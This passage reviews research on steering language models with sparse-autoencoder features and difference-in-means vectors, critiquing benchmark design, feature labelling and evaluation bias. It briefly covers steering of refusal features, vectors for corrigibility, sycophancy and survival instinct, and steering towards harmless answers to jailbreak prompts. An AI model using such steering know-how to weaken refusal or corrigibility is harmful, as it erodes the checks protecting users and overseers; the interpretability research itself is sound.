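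Jørgensen and Hansen instead used tags that people had chosen. Users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". The researchers took posts and comments from 11 forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, and measured the share of tokens in each post on which a feature was active. If this share exceeded a threshold, they counted the feature as predicting the tag. They tried thresholds from 5% to 95% and kept the best for each feature-tag pair.

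A good match should be active on most posts with the tag and few without it. The usual measure that combines the two is the F1 score. Jørgensen and Hansen used a *calibrated F1*, which adds a weight w to the false positives:

calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

TP is the number of tagged posts that the feature picks out, FP the number of untagged posts it picks out, and FN the number of tagged posts it misses. π is the share of posts with the tag. The researchers set π₀, a hypothetical share, to 0.001 for all tags so that scores for rare and common tags are comparable.

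Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", which makes w about 10. Feature A picks out 60 of these posts and 20 others, while feature B picks out 40 and only 2 others. Feature A scores higher on the ordinary F1 (0.67 to 0.56), but feature B scores higher on the calibrated F1 (0.50 to 0.33).

Users often omit tags, so some apparent false positives are correct. A post about applying for a PhD may mention Europe without having "Europe" as a tag, and a feature for Europe would correctly respond to it. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the heavy penalty for false positives still helps because it favours a high threshold, which excludes passing mentions and leaves only posts that are mainly about Europe.

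Three filters then reduced the list of matches:

1. The tag had to occur on at least 50 posts, since scores based on fewer posts varied too much.
2. The feature needed an output score of at least 0.001.
3. Of the remaining pairs, the researchers kept the 50 with the highest calibrated F1.

They tuned these settings on layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B with seven of the forums. They did not use layer 17 or the other four forums for tuning, so the results there are a fairer test of the method.

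They steered by clamping each feature on every token and adding the reconstruction error back. They tried 20 strengths on each of 20 AlpacaEval instructions. To avoid judging a strength on the replies used to choose it, they split the instructions into four groups, chose the strength on three and scored it on the fourth. They repeated this with ten different splits.

Two replies illustrate the scoring. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model steered with an "alcohol" feature answered correctly and then warned against excessive drinking. This reply scored 1.5 out of 2. When asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model steered with a "China" feature wrote a guide to Beijing. That reply got full marks for the concept but 0 overall because it ignored the instruction.

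### Near LoRA, but below prompting

For several forums, features steered about as well as LoRA had in the original study, but still worse than prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen ran prompting on the new labels, it also scored higher than it had on Neuronpedia's descriptions. They think the model understood the simpler labels better.

This weakens the comparison with LoRA. The researchers took the scores for LoRA and difference in means from Wu and colleagues, who had tested them on Neuronpedia's descriptions and at layers 20 and 31. If "baseball" is easier for a prompt than "terms related to online gambling and casinos", it is probably easier for the other methods too. According to the paper's full title, sparse autoencoders "*can* outperform simple baselines", but the only simple baseline that the researchers ran on the new labels was prompting, which outperformed the sparse autoencoders.

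As a control, they also steered with 100 randomly chosen features, using the features' Neuronpedia labels, and reported results largely consistent with the original ones. So the new procedure alone probably does not explain the gain, although it did explain most of the gain at layer 31 in the other retest.

They also argue that easier labels cannot be the whole explanation. Only one of the judge's three ratings, the concept rating, depends on the label. Features scored lower than prompting on this rating with Neuronpedia's labels, but most of that gap disappeared with the new labels. If easy labels had helped both methods equally, the gap would have remained. This is reasonable evidence that the new labels describe the features better. It is not conclusive, because the maximum rating is 2, and a method already scoring close to that has less room to improve than one that scores low.

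A more informative experiment compared the features selected by the method with randomly chosen ones, keeping the original Neuronpedia labels for both groups. The selected features still steered better, even when the selection did not use the output score. Matching features to tags therefore finds features that are easier to steer with, as well as giving them better labels. A feature that follows one topic closely enough to match a tag may also have a cleaner decoder direction or a more accurate Neuronpedia label.

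When Jørgensen and Hansen removed the output score from the selection, their results fell only modestly. This seems to disagree with Arad and colleagues, who considered the score decisive, but the two studies used very different thresholds. Jørgensen and Hansen required a score of only 0.001, and at that threshold the filter added just 0.080 and 0.028 in the earlier study too. Arad and colleagues found the large gain at layer 20 with a threshold of 0.1.

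The autoencoder's sparsity also made little difference. The main results come from very sparse autoencoders, with about ten active features per token, but less sparse ones steered about as well.

The judge made some plain mistakes. It gave a concept score of 0 to a reply in which a "cavalry" feature turned a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse, and to another in which a "Spain" feature made the model write a code comment in Spanish. Such errors lower any method's scores, but they may affect features more, since a feature's effect is often related to its label without matching it exactly. In a small trial, Danish students rated some replies more generously than the judge did, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method.

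They also tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B and could not steer it well. The positive results of both retests therefore come from Gemma 2 models and the Gemma Scope autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking what a feature means than for use in products.

### One strength for all features, or one for each

Wu and colleagues report that in AxBench they chose the best steering factor separately for each method and each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one value for all features, and they present choosing a separate strength for each feature as a change from it. Wu and colleagues' account is clearly the one to believe, because they also plot how the chosen factors were distributed across concepts, and there would be no distribution to plot if all concepts had shared one factor.

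Both studies chose a steering strength for each feature, but the retest used 20 instructions to choose it, while the original used ten. The additional instructions should reduce the number of badly chosen strengths, but they seem unlikely to close most of the gap with LoRA.

Clamping is another difference, and based on the original results, it should have lowered scores. Wu and colleagues got an average score of 0.088 when they clamped features and 0.165 when they added the decoder direction. The gap is surprising because the two operations should be the same on nearly every token.

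One possible explanation is that the clamping formula Wu and colleagues print omits the encoder's bias and the threshold that sets small values to zero. Without them, a feature that should be inactive still has some positive or negative value on almost every token, and clamping subtracts that value. If their experiment followed the printed formula, clamping to even a small target could have changed the activations a great deal. That would fit their finding, which they considered odd, that weak clamping had similar effects to strong clamping. Jørgensen and Hansen used an encoder with both the bias and the threshold, so the earlier result may not apply to their version.

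### Predicting the required strength from a feature's neighbours

Computing the output score takes one run of the model for each feature. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how easily a feature steers without running the model, by comparing the feature's decoder direction with those of the other features in the dictionary. Their main measure, *neighbour density*, is the average cosine similarity between a feature and its 50 nearest neighbours.

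They tested features related to refusal on 100 prompts about harmful subjects. For each feature, they looked for the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features in crowded neighbourhoods tended to need less strength, with a rank correlation at layer 20 of −0.546 in Gemma 2 9B and −0.288 in the 2B model.

The proposed reason is that steering with one feature also steers weakly towards its neighbours. If many of them promote refusal too, their small contributions add up. In support, Khan and colleagues found that the neighbours of easily steered features had an average cosine of 0.129 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. However, they defined the refusal direction as the average of the features they had selected. A feature whose neighbours point that way probably points that way itself, so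 crowding may only indicate that a feature is more closely related to refusal. Comparing features by their own cosine with the refusal direction would help separate the two explanations.

The prediction is useful mainly for ranking features. A regression on the geometric measures explained almost none of the variation in the required strength, so someone would still have to search for the right value. The correlation disappeared at layer 24 of the 2B model and was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, at −0.266 or closer to zero. Qwen3 8B showed no correlation among the features that responded to steering. The refusal counts were also rough, because the keyword search that produced them found only 57.5% of the refusals in a checked sample.

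Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, which matter particularly here. If a crowded feature is easy to steer with because steering it also activates its neighbours, some of those neighbours may be unrelated to refusal. The easiest features to steer with could then be the least targeted.

### Adding the neighbours on purpose

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) uses neighbours differently, building on methods that steer with a hundred or more features at once. These methods usually choose the features whose activations differ most between positive and negative examples. Because of feature splitting, this selection may include one part of a concept and miss others that would steer just as well. The paper's method takes the highest-ranked features, adds each one's nearest neighbours from further down the ranking, and gives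 less similar neighbours less weight.

They tested this with four ways of ranking features, on three models and three tasks: making text less toxic, changing its sentiment, and handling conflicts between a text and what the model has learned. Adding neighbours raised the success rate in 35 of 36 comparisons, but in 29 of the 36 the change was less than two percentage points. The largest gain was from 80.8% to 85.3%, for detoxifying Llama 2 7B with features ranked by their mean difference. (The text of the paper credits this gain to another ranking method, but the table of results does not.)

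A control experiment is stronger evidence for choosing neighbours than these small gains. On the detoxification task with Gemma 2 2B, Liu and colleagues replaced the neighbours with random features from the same part of the ranking. Success fell by two to six percentage points, depending on the ranking method. So similarity to a highly ranked feature carries some information about how well a feature steers.

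It may not be information about meaning, though. In a list of examples from the same task, a feature labelled as strong frustration or anger had a cosine of 0.201 with a neighbour labelled as profanity and strong negative emotions. A feature labelled as differing perspectives in relationships had a higher cosine, 0.441, with a neighbour labelled as technical errors in programming. Either features with similar directions can represent unrelated concepts, or some of the labels are wrong. The second is a serious possibility because the labels came from Neuronpedia.

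## Steering vectors built or filtered with sparse autoencoders

Some researchers combine steering vectors with sparse autoencoders. They have used autoencoders to work out what a steering vector contains, to strengthen or remove parts of it, and to find better vectors. They have also used the same examples to compute a difference-in-means vector and to choose an autoencoder feature, which allows a more direct comparison than the AxBench retests did.

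### Why encoding a steering vector misleads

To find out what a steering vector contains, researchers can run it through the encoder and see which features become active. In early attempts, some of the active features had no visible connection to the behaviour, and vectors rebuilt from the features often steered worse than the originals. Mayne and colleagues found two reasons for this, which a small invented example illustrates.

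Suppose activations have two entries, x₁ and x₂, and x₁ is close to −10 whatever the text. The encoder has three features, and it replaces negative values with zero:

- P = x₁ + 10
- Q = x₂
- R = −x₂

The bias of 10 in P cancels the constant −10, so P is inactive on ordinary text. A positive example gives (−10, 1) and a negative one gives (−10, 4), so the steering vector, which is their difference, is (0, −3).

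| Input to the encoder | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive example (−10, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Negative example (−10, 4) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Steering vector (0, −3) | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Steering vector, lengthened (0, −10) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Zero vector (0, 0) | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Only feature Q differs between the two examples, but P and R activate when the encoder is applied to the steering vector. P activates because the subtraction removed the constant −10, while the encoder still adds its bias of 10. Scaling the vector up to the size of an ordinary activation doesn't restore the −10. Q doesn't activate because the vector lowers it by 3, and a feature's activation can't be negative. R activates because its direction is opposite to Q's, even though R was inactive on both examples.

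Mayne and colleagues found the same pattern with a corrigibility vector from layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B. The two most active features had values of 95.0 and 36.3, and the same features had values of 89.1 and 35.9 for a vector of zeros. They were also the most active features for the six other behaviours the researchers tested, which included sycophancy and survival instinct. The most active features therefore reflected the encoder's biases more than the content of any of the vectors.

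The negative components of a steering vector also matter. Of the features that were active on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts than on the positive ones. Across the seven behaviours, between 44 and 58 of the 100 features that differed most were more active on the negative prompts. One such feature, feature 14004, had a value of zero when the researchers encoded the corrigibility vector. Feature 3517, which points in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine of −0.82), became active instead, although it was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

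Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the positive and negative activations separately, then subtracting the results. In the example, this correctly gives a change of −3 in Q and none in P or R. However, each encoding introduces autoencoder error.

Even then, a steering vector may have no single correct description. Subtracting 3 from x₂ lowers Q if x₂ starts at 4, but raises R if x₂ starts at −1. The vector's effect on the features depends on the activation it is added to, which might be one reason the same vector affects different inputs so differently.

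### Choosing a vector by its effect on the text

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, encode the text that the steered model writes rather than the steering vector itself. They generate short continuations with and without the vector, run both sets through the model again, and average each feature's activation over all the tokens. The vector's effect on a feature is the difference between the two averages.

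As in the earlier studies, a feature's decoder direction often promoted something other than that feature. In two examples from Gemma 2 2B, it promoted what usually comes after the text that activates the feature. One feature is active on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January", and steering with it made the model write the digits of years. Another is active on the word "say", and steering with it raised the activation of a feature for "hello".

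*SAE-targeted steering* uses such measurements to find a vector for a chosen feature. Chalnev and colleagues measured the effects of 50,000 steering vectors, all of them decoder directions from a larger autoencoder at the same layer, and fitted a linear map:

predicted effects = xM + b

Here x is a steering vector, M has one column per feature, and b holds the changes that steering causes whatever its direction. The vector for feature j is

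s = M_j / ‖M_j‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

scaled to length one. The first term is the direction with the largest predicted effect on feature j. The second counteracts the changes that come with steering in general.

The aim is to raise one feature without changing the others, but the formula does not constrain the others. For example, if the target feature has column (3, 4), another feature has column (0, 5), and b is ignored, the formula picks the direction (0.6, 0.8), which raises the target by 5 and the other feature by 4. The direction (1, 0) would raise the target by 3 and leave the other unchanged. Chalnev and colleagues also tried using the pseudoinverse of M to solve for a vector that leaves other features unchanged, but it did much worse, with an average score of 0.120 against 0.360.

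They suggest that the measurements already account for side effects. For each of the 50,000 vectors, they chose the strength that raised the model's prediction loss by a fixed amount. A vector that disturbs many features reaches that increase at a low strength, so its measured effect on any one feature is small. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it separately.

The comparison covered nine topics. For each method and strength, the model generated 256 continuations of "I think", and GPT-4o mini rated how well they covered the topic and how coherent they were. The researchers scaled both ratings to between 0 and 1, multiplied them, and reported the highest product at any strength.

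| Task | Contrastive vector | Decoder direction | SAE-targeted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2B | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.538 |
| Weddings, 2B | 0.177 | 0.263 | 0.543 |
| Christianity, 2B | 0.349 | 0.090 | 0.330 |
| Conspiracy, 2B | 0.375 | 0.232 | 0.373 |
| Average of nine, 2B | 0.217 | 0.129 | 0.360 |
| Average of nine, 9B | 0.253 | 0.218 | 0.338 |

The targeted vector has the best average on both models, but a few topics account for much of its lead. Without London and weddings, the averages on the 2B model are 0.308 for the targeted vector and 0.246 for the contrastive one. On the 9B model, each won four topics and they practically tied on the ninth. The contrastive vector for London never produced the city's name, even at high strengths, so its contrast data may simply have been poor. (An earlier version of the paper had a bug in the contrastive baseline, which the researchers corrected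 after a reader found it.)

The judge may also have inflated the targeted vectors' lead. At moderate strengths, these vectors raised coherence from the unsteered model's 0.64 to about 0.71. Subtracting the Mb term alone had the same effect, but it also filled the text with proper nouns, which the judge may have mistaken for coherence. Inflating scores by about a tenth could not explain a score two thirds higher than the contrastive vector's, but it could determine which vector scores higher on topics where the results are close.

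For plain features, a decoder direction steered worse on average than a contrastive vector, as in AxBench. On the 9B model the gap was small, and the decoder direction steered better on five of the nine topics.

The decoder directions may need much the same correction for every feature. Chalnev and colleagues computed a single rotation that turns decoder directions into steering vectors and used it for all nine topics, again subtracting the Mb term. The resulting vectors averaged 0.312 on the 2B model, which is most of the way from plain features to fully targeted vectors. The rotation also works for features whose effects nobody has measured, which helps because measuring thousands of vectors requires generating a lot of text.

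### One feature or a mean difference from the same prompts

The targeted vectors used 50,000 measured examples, while the contrastive vectors used only a set of prompts. Xie used the same data to build a steering vector and to choose a sparse autoencoder feature. Each prompt came in two versions, one plain and one with an added instruction or worked examples. The steering vector was the average difference between the two versions' activations. To find the feature, Xie listed the most active features at the last token of each version and kept those that ranked highly only with the addition.

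This filter removed features that would otherwise have looked important. For requests to answer in JSON, a format for structured data, two of the most active features concerned programming in general. They were active with or without the instruction, and steering with them did nothing useful.

The first tests used formatting tasks from IFEval, a benchmark in which a program can check whether replies follow the instructions. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B had to follow a format that the prompt did not mention. The table gives the percentage of correct replies.

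| Format | Mean difference | Best single feature |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 97.6 | 43.9 |
| All lower case | 95.6 | 92.2 |
| All capitals | 65.5 | 81.6 |

Neither method was better overall. The mean difference did far better on JSON, where another feature with a JSON-related label scored zero. The feature did better on capital letters, where it also beat a written instruction (70.1%). Its label, "rules and conditions in user agreements", doesn't mention capital letters, though legal documents often use them. The two methods did about equally well in ten languages.

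Steering with a single feature failed when the task was to include a particular word, because nearly the same features were active with and without the instruction. This is probably because each prompt asked for a different word, so no single feature represented the task.

Xie multiplied the mean difference by 2 and the feature's direction by 200, but the vectors' original lengths also differed, so it is unclear which method changed the activations more. For JSON and lower case, Xie tried several features but only one mean difference. Xie ran each experiment once.

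For mathematics, Xie steered the base models with a strength that started at 600 for the 2B model and 400 for the 9B model, then fell to about 1 after eight or nine tokens. Xie rescaled each steered activation to its original norm. The next table shows accuracy on GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of school word problems.

| Method | GSM8K, 2B | GSM8K, 9B | SVAMP, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8 | 22.4 | 64.7 |
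| Mean difference | 13.0 | 58.7 | 56.0 |
| One added word ("If" or "First") | 16.4 | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| Single feature | 18.9 | 52.2 | 70.8 |
| One added word ("Since" or "to") | 18.4 | 51.6 | 68.3 |
| Eight worked examples | 27.3 | 69.7 | 80.6 |

The feature beat the mean difference in seven of eight combinations of model and test, and Xie concludes that features are better for mathematical reasoning. But the mean difference made the 2B model begin its replies with "If", and adding that word to the prompt gave similar accuracy. Steering with the feature was similar to adding "Since". In all the tests, each method scored within 3.4 percentage points of adding its matching word. Because the steering strength fades so fast, both methods may have done little more than choose how the reply began, and "Since" is a better opening than "If" for these problems. The results are therefore weak evidence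 about which method finds a cleaner direction for reasoning.

The accuracy scoring is also lenient, since a reply counts as correct if the right number appears anywhere in it, which favors replies that show their working.

### Contrasts between feature activations

Using one feature discards every other difference between the two sets of examples. Several methods keep more of them by following the order that Mayne and colleagues proposed, encoding first and subtracting afterwards. To see how these methods relate to an ordinary difference in means, one can write both averages in terms of features and subtract. The decoder's bias cancels, which leaves

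v = Δz_1 d_1 + Δz_2 d_2 + … + Δz_F d_F + Δe

Here Δz_f is the difference in feature f's average activation between the positive and negative examples, and Δe is the difference in average error. A method that keeps every feature therefore reproduces the ordinary steering vector, apart from Δe. Any improvement must come from the choice of terms to drop or strengthen.

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, compares a new method with two existing ways of doing this. *SAE-CAA* keeps only the features with the largest positive and negative differences and drops the rest, including the error. *SDCV* multiplies the activations of selected features by a factor m before decoding, and then restores the error. Written out, its vector before rescaling is

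v + (m − 1) × (the selected terms Δz_f d_f)

which is the ordinary difference in means with extra weight on some features. At m = 1 it is exactly the difference in means.

Morise's method, DESSIRT, considers how often each feature is active instead of how strongly. If a feature is active on a share p of one dataset and q of another, the amount it tells us about which dataset a text came from is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*,

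H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). With shares of 0.5 and 0.1, the result is 0.15 bits. With 0.4 and 0, it is 0.24 bits. The gap between the shares is 0.4 in both cases, but a feature that never occurs in one dataset is better at telling them apart.

DESSIRT does not simply pick the features with the highest divergence. It looks for a combination of decoder directions that should bring the total divergence from the target dataset down:

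1. Measure how often each feature is active in the target text and in the starting text.
2. For a candidate vector, use the encoder's weights to estimate how these frequencies would change.
3. Add features one at a time, always taking the one that brings the predicted frequencies closest to the target.
4. Skip any feature whose predicted departure from general text exceeds a set budget.

The second step doesn't run the language model, so it takes much less compute than the measurements for SAE-targeted steering. But it is less direct, because it predicts what the autoencoder would detect at the steered layer without accounting for what the later layers do.

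In the main test, models wrote a question about a debate topic while being steered towards one of seven kinds, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives. A judge model classified each of 200 questions. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, Morise reports the highest share judged to be the intended kind among settings that kept the format nearly perfect. Averaged over the seven kinds, DESSIRT scored 0.87 at layer 20 and 0.95 at layer 31, while SDCV scored 0.86 and 0.88. A written instruction averaged 0.82, lowered mainly by its score of 0.26 for questions about scope.

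DESSIRT's advantage is therefore small. At layer 31, most of it comes from questions about scope, and without them the averages are 0.95 and 0.93. DESSIRT was also tried with two budget values at each strength, which gave it more chances at a high score. The same judge model had filtered the text used to build the vectors, which gave both steering methods an advantage over the written instruction.

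Without a plain difference in means in the comparison, we can't tell whether the autoencoder helped. SDCV's first term is the difference in means, and with a small enough m, SDCV would behave almost identically to that difference alone.

In a second experiment, on safety, Morise steered Llama 3.1 8B towards harmless answers to jailbreak prompts. A simpler version of DESSIRT got the best overall safety scores. Of its ten most influential features, only four were active on dangerous subjects or on phrases that agree to or refuse a request. The other six were active on phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing", and a person choosing features by their labels would probably have missed them. SDCV tended to select features that were much more active in one dataset than in the other, while DESSIRT also selected features whose activity hardly differed between the two.

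### An autoencoder trained on differences

The methods so far all use an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) train one on differences between activations, so that its training data resembles steering vectors. They aim to split a difference-in-means vector into parts that each represent one concept.

One method starts with a positive and a negative set of replies, such as medical answers and answers to general instructions. For each token in the positive set, it finds the token in the negative set with the most similar activation and subtracts that activation. This should cancel what the two tokens share and leave the effect of the context. The subtractions produce many small steering vectors. An autoencoder is then trained to reconstruct these vectors using 16 features, about four of which are active at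 a time. Its decoder has no bias, so every reconstructed vector is a sum of the 16 feature directions alone.

This autoencoder accurately reconstructs ordinary difference-in-means vectors. After the researchers scaled each vector to the typical length of the training data, the reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals. Between 9 and 14 of the 16 features were active, which supports the claim that each vector was a mixture. The difference between unsafe and safe replies contained parts that work against each other, including directions that make a model call a request illegal.

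The researchers filtered the 16 directions because not all were usable. A language model described how each direction changed a model's replies. The researchers then kept a direction only if its description was judged to be relevant to the dataset, to match the direction's effect on new instructions, and not to duplicate another direction. For the medical data, the remaining directions included ones for cell signalling, treatment, disease and research studies.

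To test the learned directions, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered replies to 128 instructions and had a judge name the most prominent new concept in each reply. They turned these names into vectors with a text-embedding model and computed the average cosine between them. A high average means that steering introduced similar concepts whatever the instruction. They repeated the procedure with 16 randomly chosen training differences in place of the 16 learned directions, and with directions from *singular value decomposition* (SVD), a standard method that finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors is largest. The numbers in brackets in the table show how many directions survived the filter.

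| Data, model and layer | DiffMean | Autoencoder | Random differences | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Qwen 2.5 7B, 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.209 (3) | 0.396 (4) |
| Medical, Qwen 2.5 7B, 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.187 (2) | 0.452 (3) |
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B, 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.249 (1) | 0.554 (5) |
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B, 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.389 (2) | 0.325 (1) |
| Unsafe, Qwen 2.5 7B, 13 | 0.504 | 0.438 (7) | 0.549 (2) | 0.384 (7) |
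| Unsafe, Qwen 2.5 7B, 20 | 0.241 | 0.423 (5) | 0.230 (1) | 0.446 (4) |
| Unsafe, Llama 3.1 8B, 15 | 0.193 | 0.551 (6) | 0.276 (2) | 0.373 (4) |
| Unsafe, Llama 3.1 8B, 23 | 0.155 | 0.291 (4) | – (0) | 0.385 (1) |

The learned directions beat the difference in means in seven of the eight rows. But randomly chosen differences, made without an autoencoder, also beat it in five of the seven rows where any passed the filter. The filter explains this, because it rejects directions whose effect varies from one instruction to the next, so those that pass are likely to score well on consistency. The difference in means did not have to pass the filter, and it had only one candidate, while the other methods had at least 16.

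Averaged over the seven rows, the difference in means scores 0.235, the random differences 0.298 and the learned directions 0.419. Choosing at random and then filtering achieves about a third of the learned directions' improvement over the difference in means. This is a rough estimate of the filter's contribution, because it rests on only 13 random vectors.

The autoencoder does not account for all of the remaining two thirds either. Over all eight rows, SVD averages 0.414 and the autoencoder 0.403, so the older and simpler method is just as consistent. Splitting the differences into common directions seems to help, but the consistency scores are no reason to prefer an autoencoder for it.

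The autoencoder's clearer advantage is the number of usable directions it finds. Over the eight rows, 36 of its 128 candidates passed the filter, compared with 13 of 128 random differences and 29 of 256 candidates from SVD (which has twice as many because each direction can point either way). Its directions from the unsafe data were also more closely related to that data, while several from SVD concerned safety precautions or empathy. In one setting, Hiramatsu and colleagues increased the number of candidate features from 16 to 128, and the number that passed rose from 7 to 33, with more specific features among them. Only 11 of 128 SVD directions passed.

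The consistency score also tends to be higher for narrow vectors, which don't necessarily steer better. The difference in means for unsafe replies at layer 13 of Qwen scored 0.504 because it happened to represent little besides cyberattacks. A vector for medicine in general might reasonably bring up nutrition in a reply about cooking and injuries in one about sport, but this would lower its score. The pushes were also large, between 0.6 and 1.2 times the length of a typical activation, and some of the steered replies were repetitive gibberish. The unsplit vector may still be better for a user who wants medical language in general, but the consistency scores aren't enough to determine whether it is.

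## What a fair comparison requires

People usually compare steering vectors with features to answer one of two questions. The scientific question is whether a feature's decoder direction represents a concept better than a difference in means does, which requires keeping everything except the direction the same. The engineering question is which method changes a model's behaviour best in practice. In that case, each method can use the layer and operation that suit it, provided that all of them get the same data and the same amount of searching. The studies on AxBench fit neither case exactly, because several things varied at once.

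### How four designs differ

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on the AxBench concepts with 15 measures, most of them for side effects. The table compares its design with those of the original benchmark and its two retests.

| | Wu and colleagues | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 model and layers | 2B: 10, 20; 9B: 20, 31 | 9B: 20, 31 | 9B: 17, 32 | 2B: 20; 9B: 20 |
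| Concepts | Feature descriptions | The same, minus filtered features | Forum tags that matched a feature | Feature descriptions |
| Operation on the feature | Add the decoder direction | Raise the feature, pass on the reconstruction | Clamp, restore the error | Steer with the decoder direction |
| Strengths × instructions | 14 × 10 | 14 × 10 | 20 × 20 | A range for each method |
| Judge | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A GPT-4o model | GPT-4o mini |
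| Own run of difference in means | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Only the studies in the first and last columns tested features and difference in means under the same procedure. A score from one column gives little information about a score from another.

Testing every method at the same layer can still favour some of them. Yang and colleagues used layer 20 in both models because the developers of three trained methods had used it. In the original results, difference in means did much worse at layer 20 of the 2B model than at layer 10. A comparison that addresses the scientist's question should test the directions at several layers. For the engineer's question, the layer should be chosen separately for each method, and the trials needed to choose it should count towards that method's budget.

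### The examples and the concepts

AxBench's training examples had a flaw that hurt some methods more than others. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive replies, but the model to be steered wrote the negative ones. The negatives also came from a fixed mixture of text, code and mathematics, while the positives came only from the category that suited the concept. The difference in means between positives and negatives therefore reflects the concept, the difference in style between the two models, and often a difference in subject. The fine-tuning methods discarded the negatives, and the feature-based methods used no examples.

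Yang and colleagues avoided this by having one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write 72 pairs of replies per concept. Both replies in a pair answer the same instruction, but only one contains the concept.

The list of concepts should favour neither method, but AxBench's descriptions and the matched forum tags both ensured that each concept had a corresponding feature. A neutral list would come from another source, such as the behaviours that users complain about, and researchers would finalise it before looking at any features.

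### Three operations called SAE steering

The phrase "SAE steering" covers three different changes to an activation x. Wu and colleagues add the decoder direction d_f, while Jørgensen and Hansen clamp the feature and restore the reconstruction error e. Arad and colleagues, as they describe their procedure, raise the feature by s times the largest activation of any feature on the prompt, a_max. They then pass on the reconstruction without the error:

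x′ = x − e + s·a_max·d_f

This formula leaves out the error even at s = 0, so a study that uses it should report results both at that setting and for the untouched model.

Steering strengths also need a common unit, such as the average activation length at the layer, which Raj and Hiramatsu and colleagues used. On AxBench the unit was a concept's largest activation, taken from Neuronpedia for features and from the test data for vectors. To check whether the difference in source mattered, Wu and colleagues computed the features' unit from the test data too. The average score fell from 0.165 to 0.152, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

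### Counting the search

AxBench uses 14 steering strengths on ten instructions, which makes 140 replies per concept. Jørgensen and Hansen use 20 strengths on 20 instructions, which makes 400 replies per feature. Because they test 50 features for each forum and layer, each combination of forum and layer requires 20,000 replies after the search for the features.

At six seconds per output score, that search would take a single graphics card about 27 hours for a 16,000-feature dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen compared each feature with each tag at 19 thresholds. They also adjusted their method's settings by hand over a few rounds, looking at steering results each time. Those trials belong in the budget too, though nobody can say exactly how many replies they should count as.

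Prompts received far less tuning. Wu and colleagues had a language model write one prompt per concept and scored it without trying alternatives. The 400 replies that Jørgensen and Hansen used for a single feature would be enough to test 40 prompts on ten instructions each.

Giving each method an equal number of replies is a reasonable rule for the engineer's question, since running the model is the main use of compute that all methods share. The rule leaves out the compute used to train the autoencoder. It is better to report that separately, because the same dictionary can be used for every later concept, and counting all of its training against one concept would be unfair.

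### How searching inflates a score

Suppose 50 features steer equally well, with a true average score of 0.30. Each is scored on 20 replies, and the scores of single replies have a standard deviation of 0.8. The average of 20 replies then has a standard error of 0.8 / √20, or about 0.18. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 50 measured averages will be, on average, about 0.70, which is 2.25 standard errors above the true average.

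This is pure luck, and it is more than five times as large as the 0.074 by which difference in means led the features on AxBench. The expected bias is 0.56 standard errors for the better of two candidates, 1.70 for the best of 14 and 3.24 for the best of 1,000. (Neighbouring strengths of one vector produce similar replies, so their errors are not independent and the best of 14 strengths gains less.)

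Scoring the winner again on new instructions removes the bias, because the luck does not carry over. The feature from the example would fall back to about 0.30. AxBench and both retests hold out instructions for this purpose. Yang and colleagues did not when they picked one strength per method for their tests of other languages and smaller training sets, and they acknowledge that this may inflate the results. The bias is probably small, because they averaged over hundreds of concepts. With 5,000 replies and the same standard deviation, the best of 14 equally effective strengths would gain only 0.02 from luck.

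Testing on new instructions does not make a comparison fair if one method is tested on easier concepts. Suppose two methods both score 1.0 on the same five concepts and 0.2 on another five, so each averages 0.6. If one team drops the five hard concepts, its method averages 1.0, and will do so again on any number of new instructions. It then looks far better than the other method, which still averages 0.6 on all ten concepts, even though the two perform equally well.

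Arad and colleagues' filter creates this risk. In their tests across all layers, a threshold of 0.01 discarded about 60% of the features. A fair comparison requires running the rival methods on the concepts that remain, and also reporting a score for the full list, using the unfiltered feature wherever the filter found nothing.

Hiramatsu and colleagues argue that filtering is part of their method because many raw directions are unusable. That is fair if filtering is allowed for the other methods too. In their results, random differences that passed the filter also tended to beat the unfiltered difference in means.

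### Measuring the intended effect

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) sets out four requirements for a test of steering. The test should use open-ended replies, take the model's probabilities into account, allow comparisons between behaviours, and compare the steered model with the unsteered one.

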